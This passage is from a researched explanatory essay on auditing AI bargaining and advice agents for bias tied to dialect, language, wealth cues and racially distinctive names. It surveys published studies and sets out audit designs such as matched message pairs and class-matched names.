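An audit of opening or agreed prices would show no gap here, because the difference is in the concessions. That difference costs both the owner and Washington money. If Washington were less patient and accepted the bicycle at $110, he would pay $10 more than Becker and gain nothing from the deal.

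Total surplus can also hide unequal treatment, because it is the same whatever price the two sides agree on. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people with language models and notes that similar totals can hide important differences in how the players bargain.

In *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024), researchers assigned pictures to GPT-4o and its opponent, and the opponent's picture changed the model's later offers. When its own picture scored 1 for aggressiveness, GPT-4o offered an average of $57.11 to an opponent whose picture also scored 1 and $51.77 to one whose picture scored 7. The opponent's picture seems to have affected offers only after a rejection, so an audit of first offers would probably have missed the effect. Claude 3 Haiku's offers did not depend on the opponent's picture.

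*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) found much larger differences between languages after the opening offers than in them. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled in English or Korean over 12 items from an online marketplace, in 432 negotiations of up to 16 turns each. The seller always opened at the listing price. The study measured offers as a share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices. If the buyer hoped to pay $80 for a bicycle and the seller hoped to get $120, the buyers' first offers would differ by about $1 between the languages, which could be chance, but sellers would come down about $14 further in Korean. The two sides reached agreement in 77.3% of the Korean negotiations and 52.5% of the English ones.

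This study did not isolate the effect of a partner's identity, because the instructions changed language along with the conversation, and the buyer and seller always shared a language. The seller may have treated Korean-speaking buyers more generously, or the buyers may have bargained differently. The study is still useful to auditors because it found a 25-point gap in agreement even though first offers were nearly equal.

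The agreed prices in this experiment are hard to compare between languages because the deals involved different mixes of buyers. On the same bicycle, prices would average about $101 in English and $91 in Korean. But buyers instructed to be cooperative and concede readily made 63% of the English deals and 43% of the Korean ones. These buyers nearly always reached a deal in both languages, while other buyers often walked away in English.

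Counting each failed negotiation as a gain of zero reduces this problem. Suppose the buyers would pay up to $120 for the bicycle and the sellers would accept as little as $80. The published averages then imply that buyers gained about $10 per negotiation in English and $23 in Korean, while sellers gained about $11 in English and $8 in Korean, despite making many more deals in Korean.

Few studies vary the partner's race or gender through a whole sale. Khaki and Choi did so in *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). GPT-4 Turbo played male and female buyers and sellers from four racial groups, and the researchers either revealed or hid the other player's identity. Buyers and sellers made more profit when they knew the other player's race and gender.

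An agent with this information may have adjusted its price to what it expected the partner to accept, as the Chicago dealers may have done. But a higher average profit does not show which groups paid higher prices. Any extra personal detail might also make a model bargain harder, which a study could easily check by revealing the partner's favourite colour instead. Khaki and Choi also found that giving buyers an additional persona to improve their bargaining could reduce the disparities. The result for a partner therefore depends partly on how that partner bargains, and an audit with only one style of buyer could overstate or understate the gap.

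Asking partners whether they are happy with the deal would not be a reliable substitute for an audit. In the GPT-4o negotiations, buyers who faced a high opening price paid more, yet they were more satisfied than other buyers in 32 of 50 cases. The researchers attribute this to buyers seeing the reduction from the opening price as a success. If people react the same way, a buyer who gets an inflated opening price because of his name could pay more than others and still be happy with the deal.

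## Do dialect, language and signs of status change the treatment?

A buyer who gives no name still leaves cues to their identity in a message. Grammar and spelling can suggest where the buyer comes from, and mentioning a job or neighbourhood can suggest how much money they have. Language models respond to such cues in many tests, but few of them involve bargaining. No published audit seems to have compared the prices an agent asks for when it receives the same offer in two dialects.

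### One message in two guises

Since 1960, sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique to study attitudes to speech. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. If one person records both versions, differences in the judgements should come from the language or dialect.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh in which one speaker telephoned the same landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, the speaker got substantially fewer appointments when using African American English or Chicano English.

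Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to test language models. They put texts into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". One text, in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy".

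The score for a word is the difference between two logarithms:

*q* = ln *P*(word | dialect text) − ln *P*(word | standard text)

If the probability of "lazy" is 1.0% after the standard text and 1.2% after the dialect text, *q* is ln(1.2), or about 0.18.

Hofmann and colleagues compared 2,019 tweets in African American English with their translations into Standard American English. They also compared unrelated tweets from Black and white writers. This second comparison keeps the usual differences in topic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The two comparisons gave similar results.

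The newest of the 12 model versions tested was GPT-4, from 2023. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive associations, such as "brilliant". When the models had only text in African American English to go on, the strongest associations were all negative. Training on human feedback had improved the models' associations with the named group but not with the dialect. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers.

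The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors produced different results, so a general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't fully explain the pattern.

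These judgements are about strangers, and the models had no money to divide. An agent with the same associations might ask a buyer for a deposit or refuse to lower its price, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test that.

### Dialect in later models

The dialect penalty has persisted in later models, although it is often small. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate pairs of tweets for 12 traits. The versions in African American English got worse ratings on nearly every trait. The gaps grew when the model saw both versions together, as an agent might if two buyers wrote about the same bicycle. The average effect in DeepSeek-V3 was about 52% larger when it saw both.

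The largest gaps in separate ratings were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. These traits describe writing at least as much as the writer, and the prompts asked about the tweet's content. The gap for determination was negligible, though that trait might matter more to a seller wondering whether a buyer will turn up.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The models then made decisions about the writers of the two versions, such as which should visit a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. All ten models' decisions followed stereotypes about dialect speakers. But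 the models had to match two people with two options, so even a faint association could decide the answer, whereas a seller's agent can quote two buyers the same price.

In the German study, naming the dialect increased bias more than using it did. Kondapally and colleagues also found that labels widened the gaps in side-by-side ratings for two of the three models they tested. This differs from the earlier pattern, in which models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly. The two kinds of label may not be comparable, since developers have trained models to avoid racist statements but may have paid less attention to remarks about Bavarian.

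Abdullah and Orji tested whether prestige matters as well as race. They gave ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 260 sentences in four varieties of English (Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin). The models then scored words that might describe the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For tenants, positive words were about 20% less likely with African American English than with Standard American English (an average score of −0.22). Nigerian Standard English made positive words about 17% more likely and negative words about 7% less likely.

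The results for Nigerian Pidgin are harder to interpret. Negative words for tenants became about 20% more likely, but positive words also became about 10% more likely. For roommates, the scores for "loud" and "quiet" rose almost equally. A model with a clear stereotype would raise one and lower the other, so part of the effect may have little to do with judging the writer. The dialect effects were also only modestly larger than the effect of a person liking red rather than blue.

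Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models favoured Nigerian Standard English for tenants but disfavoured it for neighbours and roommates. The second half seems mistaken because it rests on an average over positive and negative words together, which counts a fall in negative words as a penalty. When the two are separated, negative words became less likely in both settings and positive words hardly changed. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made the formal ones unusually polished.

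Only one of these studies had real dialect speakers deal with an agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to change or return orders by chatting with a shop's customer service agent, which ran on GPT-4o. The agent worked for the shop, so the customers were its partners. It completed 50.6% of the tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the African American English speakers were that old.

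The customers wrote their own messages, so they may have differed in how much detail they gave or how soon they gave up. The test also measured whether the agent carried out a request correctly, not how generous the agent was. Still, if a purchase fails because the agent misunderstood a message, the buyer loses the whole gain from the deal, which may be more than they would lose from any likely difference in price.

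### Answers that change with the user's writing

People also reveal something about themselves in longer conversations, even without using a recognised dialect. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models, added the same new question to the end of each, and gave the result to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. In the salary task, the question stated the job, company, location, education and experience, and asked what starting salary the user should get.

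Both models recommended lower salaries to users who were not white. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and older users got lower figures. The largest average difference was just over $400. The models gave a single number at temperature zero, so random sampling did not add noise.

It is less clear how much of the difference was due to style, because the models may also have responded to topic, nationality or explicit statements of identity. Many conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and the analysis of ethnicity did not adjust for where people were born.

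In this study, the model advises the writer. A user who asks for $400 less because of that advice may lose money, but nobody has bargained against them. To test the writer as a bargaining partner, an auditor could have the agent represent an employer and give it the same conversations, followed by a candidate's salary request.

### Bargaining in another language

Bargaining studies have varied language more often than dialect. In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models played 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. The four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or earlier.

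Prices hardly changed between languages, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Buyers and sellers divided a surplus of 20, and sellers got an average of 7.12 in English, 7.93 in Gujarati, 8.17 in Punjabi and 8.22 in Hindi. If the bicycle's owner would accept $80 and the buyer would pay $110, the same shares would put the price at about $90.70 in English and $92.30 in Hindi.

Results varied more by language in the ultimatum game. The average first offer was 43.3 out of 100 units in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. An audit of sales alone might therefore miss an effect of language on other kinds of bargaining.

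The instructions may have caused some of this. In the Indian-language games, each player's instructions included the lines "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly," but the English games had no equivalent. A model could take "accordingly" as a request to bargain the way it thinks a Punjabi negotiator would, for example. Rewording the instruction or writing it in the language itself gave similar results, but adding an equivalent instruction to the English games would give a better comparison.

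Eom and Khandwekar found a much larger effect when copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled in Korean and English. The deal rate was about 25 percentage points higher in Korean. A repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash gave a gap of about 14 points, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Sellers softened 11.7% of potentially offensive moves, such as rejections, in Korean and 3.6% in English. Buyers also behaved differently in the two languages. In the English negotiations where the buyer had no assigned style and the seller was in no hurry, 32 of 36 attempts broke down, and the buyer walked away in 28 of them. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the model plays a buyer in English.

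In both studies the two sides always shared a language. A low offer in Punjabi could therefore be a reaction to the partner, if the proposer expects a Punjabi speaker to settle for less, or the proposer could bargain differently when it works in Punjabi, whoever the partner is.

An auditor could separate the effect of reading another language from the effect of knowing that the buyer wrote in it. The auditor would send an English-speaking seller's agent the same offer in three forms: in English, in the same English words with a note that the buyer wrote in Korean and software translated the message, and in the original Korean. The agent would always reply in English. Suppose its average asking prices were $110, $108 and $103, in that order. The first $2 drop would be a response to the note, since the offer is identical. The other $5 would come from reading Korean. Notes that mention other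 languages would show whether the $2 drop was a response to Korean buyers or to translated messages in general.

A Korean-speaking buyer pays the same price whatever causes the difference, but the fix depends on the cause. If the agent behaves differently because it is reading Korean, translating messages before it sees them might remove the difference. Translation would not help if the agent treats people differently once it knows they speak Korean.

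### Wealth, education and occupation

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of a user's wealth change what 13 models recommend. The models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users, all named Alex, whose profiles or emails showed whether they were rich or poor. Every user made the same requests, and the models chose from the same lists at the same prices. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with usable results.

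Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Without that request, a higher price isn't necessarily bad advice, because a wealthy user may want a better seat. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a price limit in dollars brought it close to zero for most of the capable models. Stating the bicycle's value had a similar effect on GPT-4's advice about sellers, probably because in both cases the model had less to guess when it was given a number.

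The models picked up signs of wealth from emails unrelated to the request. An agent selling to a stranger usually sees much less, perhaps only a job title in an email signature, but it gains from knowing how much the buyer can afford.

High status doesn't always bring better treatment. In *Rich Dad, Poor Lad* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025), four open models that decided on college applications favoured poorer applicants, even when academic performance was equal, and did so more strongly when they had to explain their decisions. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on decisions about people of different social classes and classed between 0.42% and 33.75% of the answers as biased, depending on the model. A seller's agent could charge a cleaner less than a surgeon for the bicycle but ask only the cleaner for a deposit, so an audit that measured only the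 price or only the deposit would be misleading.

There seems to be no published audit that changes only a bargaining partner's occupation, education or professional title. The nearest evidence is the advice to Indian freelancers to charge city clients more than village clients, but that comparison involves where clients live as much as how much money they have.

### When ability to pay is a fair consideration

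Sellers ordinarily consider a buyer's ability to pay when they haggle. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that economists see bargaining as a way to find out what each buyer will pay and charge accordingly. In its tests, the most successful model sellers opened far above cost and lowered their prices over several rounds. In an ordinary sale in the United States, a seller may usually act on what a buyer reveals about their budget, because federal civil rights law protects characteristics such as race but not wealth or occupation in general. Lending rules are stricter. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

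If an agent asks a buyer for more money because it guessed their budget from their use of African American English, it is relying on a cue closely tied to race rather than on something the buyer said about money, such as "I can go up to $110." Federal law gives people of all races the same right to make contracts. Even if such guesses were right on average, they would be unfair, because the buyer would be paying a price based on other people's budgets.

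*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) contrasts pricing by race, gender, location or income with its merchant agents' method, which sets prices from each customer's choices in earlier auctions. Past choices are better evidence of what a particular person wants, but they can also differ between groups, so using them doesn't guarantee equal results.

Job titles lie somewhere in between, and an audit can show how an agent uses them. Suppose an agent asks surgeons for $115 and cleaners for $105, whatever their names, but asks Becker for $112 and Washington for $108 when the message mentions no job. The gap between the names disappears when the agent knows the job, which suggests that it was using names to guess incomes. Removing job titles from messages would make this agent rely on names more.

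Priyanshu and colleagues found a similar result when they hid users' employment details but left their finances visible. The gap in Claude Opus 4.8's insurance recommendations grew from $284 to $317 a month. Hiding the financial details largely closed the gap in most models that had shown one.

### A dialect audit of bargaining

A direct test would have buyers make the same offer for the same bicycle in African American English and Standard American English. One message might include "My brother is coming with me, and we can pay today", and the other "My brother coming with me, and we can pay today". Leaving out "is" in this position is a regular feature of the dialect.

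Native speakers should write or check every pair, because small changes in grammar can change the meaning. In African American English, "I be paying cash" means that the writer usually pays cash, not that they are paying cash now, and the difference might matter to a seller. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert questions into the dialect, following rules for 11 grammatical features. Native speakers rated the results 7.97 out of 10 for realism, and 93.7% of the questions kept their meaning when converted back. That may be good enough for exam questions, but in a bargaining audit, changed meanings in about one pair in sixteen could account for a small price gap, so speakers should correct or discard those pairs.

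Other speakers, who don't know the purpose of the study, should then rate how polite, firm and eager to buy each message sounds, because an agent might give a lower price to a politer buyer in any dialect. The two messages should also be about the same length and contain the same offer, collection time and method of payment. The auditor could also use a method from *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), in which a separate model read each conversation between a buyer and a seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay. If those estimates differ between the two versions, the auditor should find out whether the wording or the dialect caused the difference.

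The agent also has to understand both messages equally well. In the study by Zhou, Wan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered 80.4% of humanities questions correctly in Standard American English and 68.7% in African American English. The auditor can check understanding by asking the agent, in a separate session, what the buyer wants, how much the buyer has offered and when the buyer will come. The main result should include every pair, because a misunderstanding harms the buyer whatever its cause. A second analysis, limited to pairs in which the agent understood both versions, would show whether a price gap remains.

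Some messages should contain ordinary typing errors or features of another regional dialect, as in the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, because writing quality alone can affect how a model responds. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that the quality of 34 models' answers differed substantially between the most and least fluent English prompts. If the agent raises its price as much for typing errors as for African American English, the dialect may not be the cause, though its speakers would still pay more.

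The buyer's later messages should follow a script in the same dialect so the auditor can compare opening prices, concessions, deposits and completed sales. The agent should also play the buyer in half of the tests, because a high price benefits a partner who is selling.

As with names, adding message pairs helps more than running the same few pairs more times. Suppose the price gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of $2, and prices for the same message vary between runs with a standard deviation of $5. With 50 pairs and 20 runs of each version, the audit could detect an average gap of about $1.00 with 80% probability. With 10 pairs and 100 runs of each version, it would take the same 2,000 calls, but the smallest gap it could detect with the same probability would be about $1.90.

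## Is the cause identity, or something else the cue suggests?

A dialect audit could show that an agent asks for more money when a buyer leaves out "is", but not that the agent took the buyer for a Black man and charged him more for that reason. Every paired audit has this limit. Random assignment proves that a piece of text changed the price, but people usually want to draw a conclusion about the identity the agent perceived.

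Suppose an agent asks Becker for $100 and Washington for $110. Some of the $10 difference may come from perceiving Washington as Black, some from other guesses based on the name, such as his age or how much he can spend, and some from the name itself, if the agent treats rare names differently from common ones. The audit measures only the total difference. To attribute all of it to race, the auditor has to assume that the name affects the price only through the race it suggests. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (Butler and Homola, 2017) calls this the excludability assumption.

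The cause matters because it determines which other buyers pay more. An agent that reacts to race would probably charge a Black buyer named Greg Becker more if it saw his photograph. An agent that reacts to rare names would not, but it might overcharge a white buyer with a rare name.

### What a name suggests besides race

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people what race they associated with first names from New York birth records. About 92% of the children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

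This difference affects how well a name works as a cue. People read the quarter of Black names given by the least educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the quarter given by the most educated mothers. An auditor who picks the names most often read as Black will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer family.

Surnames also affect whether people recognise a first name as Black. People recognised Black first names 82.5% of the time with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically white one. Gaddis compares three similar studies of job applications that reached different conclusions about race. In one, researchers paired common or white-sounding first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination. Weak cues may explain that result, although the studies also differed in other ways.

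*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) collected about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 full names. Respondents guessed that people with white and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. When one of the surveys stated each person's education, respondents still placed Black names in a lower social class than white names with the same degree. Even an Ivy League degree only narrowed the gap.

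These surveys asked people directly about class, which an employer reading a résumé may never think about. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from names. The surveys therefore show what a name can suggest about class, but not how much that suggestion contributes to any gap in callbacks or prices.

Names also suggest age. Sasha Shen Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggest an age, and that people more often read older-sounding names as white. An agent that favoured older borrowers, as all five models did in Lerman and Dover's loan scenario, could therefore seem to favour white borrowers. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database that can help auditors avoid this problem. It covers the perceived race of 1,000 first names and has ratings of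 336 of them on 26 other characteristics.

Language models make similar guesses, but not to the same degree. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 full names to four models and ten volunteers for *AgentFairBench*, an audit of hiring, lending and medical decisions. The volunteers rated Black names as lower status 56% of the time. The models did so between 0% and 93% of the time, and none rated a white name as lower status. The volunteers also assumed that 95% of the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad, so Morla and colleagues decline to interpret any result for those names as an effect of race.

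In the four hiring tests in Morla and colleagues' audit that showed a significant group difference, white men's names unexpectedly got the lowest scores, by a small margin. The volunteers had rated Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest name to pronounce, so the models may have been marking down names that are hard to pronounce. The researchers removed both names with the surname Schroeder and repeated the analysis. The pattern went in the same direction in three of the four tests and grew stronger in two, which is some evidence against that explanation.

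### Does class count as part of race?

Some scholars argue that trying to remove these associations is a mistake. Crabtree and colleagues cite Sen and Wasow's description of race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of attributes such as ancestry, skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class. On this view, discrimination works partly through people's assumption that a Black man is poor, so an auditor who holds assumed income fixed removes part of the effect the audit was supposed to measure.

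The opposing view is that a name is a poor stand-in for race if it also suggests class, so auditors should compare names that suggest the same class. Otherwise, a finding of racial discrimination may really be about class, and a remedy aimed at race could fail. Crabtree and colleagues point out that this approach assumes perceived race does not affect perceived class, an assumption their own surveys give reason to doubt.

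The two sides are answering different questions. If the agent's price gap falls from $10 to $4 once both buyers state the same budget, Washington faces a $10 difference when he says nothing about money, and $4 of it remains when the agent doesn't have to guess his budget. An auditor can report both figures, as long as the report doesn't call the $10 an effect of race "with everything else equal".

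However, the bundle argument does not justify counting every association as part of race. An agent may infer that Washington has little money from his perceived race, and that inference belongs in the bundle. But it may also infer this about any buyer, including a white one, whose first name is common among less educated parents. Comparing DaQuan with a white name popular among graduates would mix the two effects, and only comparing names within each race can separate them.

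### What a model assumes when the prompt doesn't say

These guesses are an instance of a more general problem. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) found it in simulated experiments where a language model plays a customer. In an experiment with people, the customer and the shop exist before the researcher picks a price, so a random price can't change what the customer paid last month. A simulated customer has no past except what the model infers from the prompt. If the prompt gives only today's price, the model can use it to guess last month's price.

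Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They asked GPT-4o mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. All three numbers rose with the current price, so raising the price also changed the imagined shop and product.

The simulated purchases were also distorted. Among about 1,000 people asked about the same products, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose, but the model's purchases rose with the price before falling.

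Gui and Toubia blame ambiguous prompts. Asking whether a customer would buy a product at $6 could be a question about what customers do in shops that happen to charge $6 (P(purchase | price = $6)). It could also be about what they would do if an experimenter set the price to $6 and changed nothing else (P(purchase | do(price = $6))). The two questions have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Models learn mostly from records of ordinary life, in which expensive products tend to be sold in expensive shops.

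A name, like a price, can suggest details that the prompt leaves out. When GPT-4 advised users on what to offer for a bicycle that the prompt did not describe, the name Washington probably suggested a cheaper or more worn bicycle than the name Becker did. The name caused the lower offer, but the two offers were probably for different bicycles.

Stating the missing facts to solve this problem can create a new distortion. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about more than price. In another test, they increased the number of characteristics describing each simulated customer from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

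Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. Their revised prompt states that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced prediction error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still far too large for most purposes. Training the model on survey answers helped much more, reducing the error to 11 points when the prompts in both training and testing included the experiment's design.

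Telling an agent that the buyer's name was assigned at random can defeat the purpose of a discrimination audit. It informs the agent that the name is unrelated to the buyer's income, and probably also reveals that the agent is being tested. The agent might then treat Becker and Washington equally, even if it would charge them different prices in an ordinary sale.

Gui and Toubia's aim also differs from an audit's. They want to predict how people behave, so a model's guess about the shop is an error. An audit aims to find out how the agent behaves, which includes guessing a buyer's income from his name. The prompt should therefore give the agent the information it would have in use, and no more. A seller's agent has information about the condition of its user's bicycle, so the prompt should describe it. The agent usually has no information about the buyer's income, so the main test should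 leave income unstated.

### Different cues, different conclusions

If perceived race alone explained differences in treatment, cues that suggest the same race should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for advice about health, salaries and the law. They indicated the user's race by a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "a Black male". The models only advised these users and did not bargain with them.

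The researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the same answers in the same proportions. Black names from three lists had an average correlation of 0.99 with one another. Names and explicit labels had a correlation of about 0.84, but African American English had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues.

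Changing the type of cue mattered more than changing the race. Answers for Black and white users with the same type of cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race with different types of cue. Part of the 0.98 is expected, because a note giving the user's name changes the prompt in much the same way whatever the name is. Still, these correlations mean that comparing a prompt that has a name with one that doesn't would mostly measure the effect of adding a name.

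The direction of the racial disparity also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, the model clearly favoured Black users with at least one cue and clearly favoured white users with another. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, though, especially since three of the sources were lists of names that nearly always agreed. Most of the disparities were small. The largest were about 8% in either direction, and GPT-5.2's salary advice ranged from 0.1% lower for Black users to 1.8% higher.

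Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found more agreement between cues. They tested six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models, and average answers were strongly correlated between cues. But the differences between groups still depended on the cue, and explicit labels tended to produce larger differences than subtler cues did. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, similarly found that models in a role-playing task wrote less stereotyped self-descriptions when a name conveyed the group than when a label did.

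### When the cue doesn't register

A cue may have little effect because the model doesn't connect it with the group. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. They told the models to make a best guess even if the evidence was weak. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

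| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name, depending on the list | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
| African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

By contrast, the four models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the intended race of every name. Morla and colleagues gave the models full names, such as Lakisha Washington, with no other text, whereas Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name, followed by a question about something else. Some of those first names, such as Naomi and Byron, are also much weaker cues to race. Researchers therefore have to measure recognition with the audit's own names and messages.

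Weak recognition dilutes a disparity. Suppose an agent sends $1.00 less to people it perceives as Black. If it perceives Washington as Black in 20% of its runs and never perceives Becker that way, the audit will find an average gap of only $0.20. In general,

measured gap = *d* × (*p*_Washington − *p*_Becker)

where *d* is the effect of being perceived as Black and each *p* is the share of runs in which the agent perceives that man as Black. The earlier trust-game design with 20 names per group and 100 runs per name would miss a gap of $0.20 about half the time. An auditor might then report no clear disparity in an agent that takes a dollar from everyone it recognises as Black.

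Dividing the $0.20 gap by 20% recovers the $1.00 only if the cue has no effect in the other 80% of runs. If the wording of Washington's messages also lowered every transfer by $0.05, the measured gap would be $0.25, and dividing by 20% would give $1.25.

OLMo 2 shows that wording can change a model's advice without any sign that the model has inferred the user's race. It never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers to the two dialects differed by about 8% on health, 4% on the law and 8% on salaries, the largest dialect gaps of the three models.

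### Why asking the model isn't enough

A model's stated inferences are an imperfect guide to what influences its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. The models divided 100 points among universities or schools according to where a person with each surname had probably studied. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. Rarity could not explain this gap, which was just as large between elite surnames and rare surnames with no link to the elite.

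The same models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Elite surnames made almost no difference to Gemini's scores. In five of the eight models, the effect was small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions (*r* = 0.20), although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence, so the models had less to guess than they would from a buyer's short message.

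Whether a model can decline to answer can also affect what an audit finds. When GPT-5.4 Mini had to divide points, it gave elite surnames 41 extra, but it declined to infer anything whenever it had that option. An auditor who always allowed it to decline would have concluded that the surnames had no effect.

Tonneau and colleagues found that salary advice followed the race a model inferred more closely than the race the cue was meant to suggest. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, but only $238 higher when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user. This suggests that the inference matters, but most of the inferences came from explicit labels and the analysis did not adjust for the type of cue, so the labels themselves may account for some of the $1,239 difference.

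### Tests that separate the explanations

Auditors can learn more from several cues than from one if the cues differ in what else they suggest. If names and dialect produce the same result, that is only weak evidence that race is the cause, because both may also suggest class. An explicit label identifies the group most clearly but is rare in real messages. Photographs are more natural, though Crabtree and colleagues warn that they may carry even more extra information than names.

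If perceived race is the cause, the gap should be larger for cues from which the agent recognises the racial group more often. Suppose an agent recognises the group from a name in 20% of runs, from a photograph in 60% and from a label in nearly all of them. Gaps of $0.20, $0.60 and $1.00 respectively would fit that explanation well, but a gap of $0.60 for every cue would not.

The recognition rates come from a manipulation check, a test of whether the cue conveyed what the auditor intended. The auditor sends the model the same messages in separate sessions, so that the question can't influence the price, and asks what race the writer probably is. Asking about age, budget, birthplace and reliability is also useful, with and without the option to decline to answer. The answers can identify explanations to test, but they can't rule any out.

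Class-matched names deal with one of the most likely alternatives. Gaddis lists Jordy among the white names that less educated mothers tend to choose and Jake among those of more educated mothers. Suppose a seller's agent asks for these average prices:

| | Less educated mothers | More educated mothers |
|---|---|---|
| White name | Jordy: $106 | Jake: $100 |
| Black name | DaQuan: $110 | Jabari: $104 |

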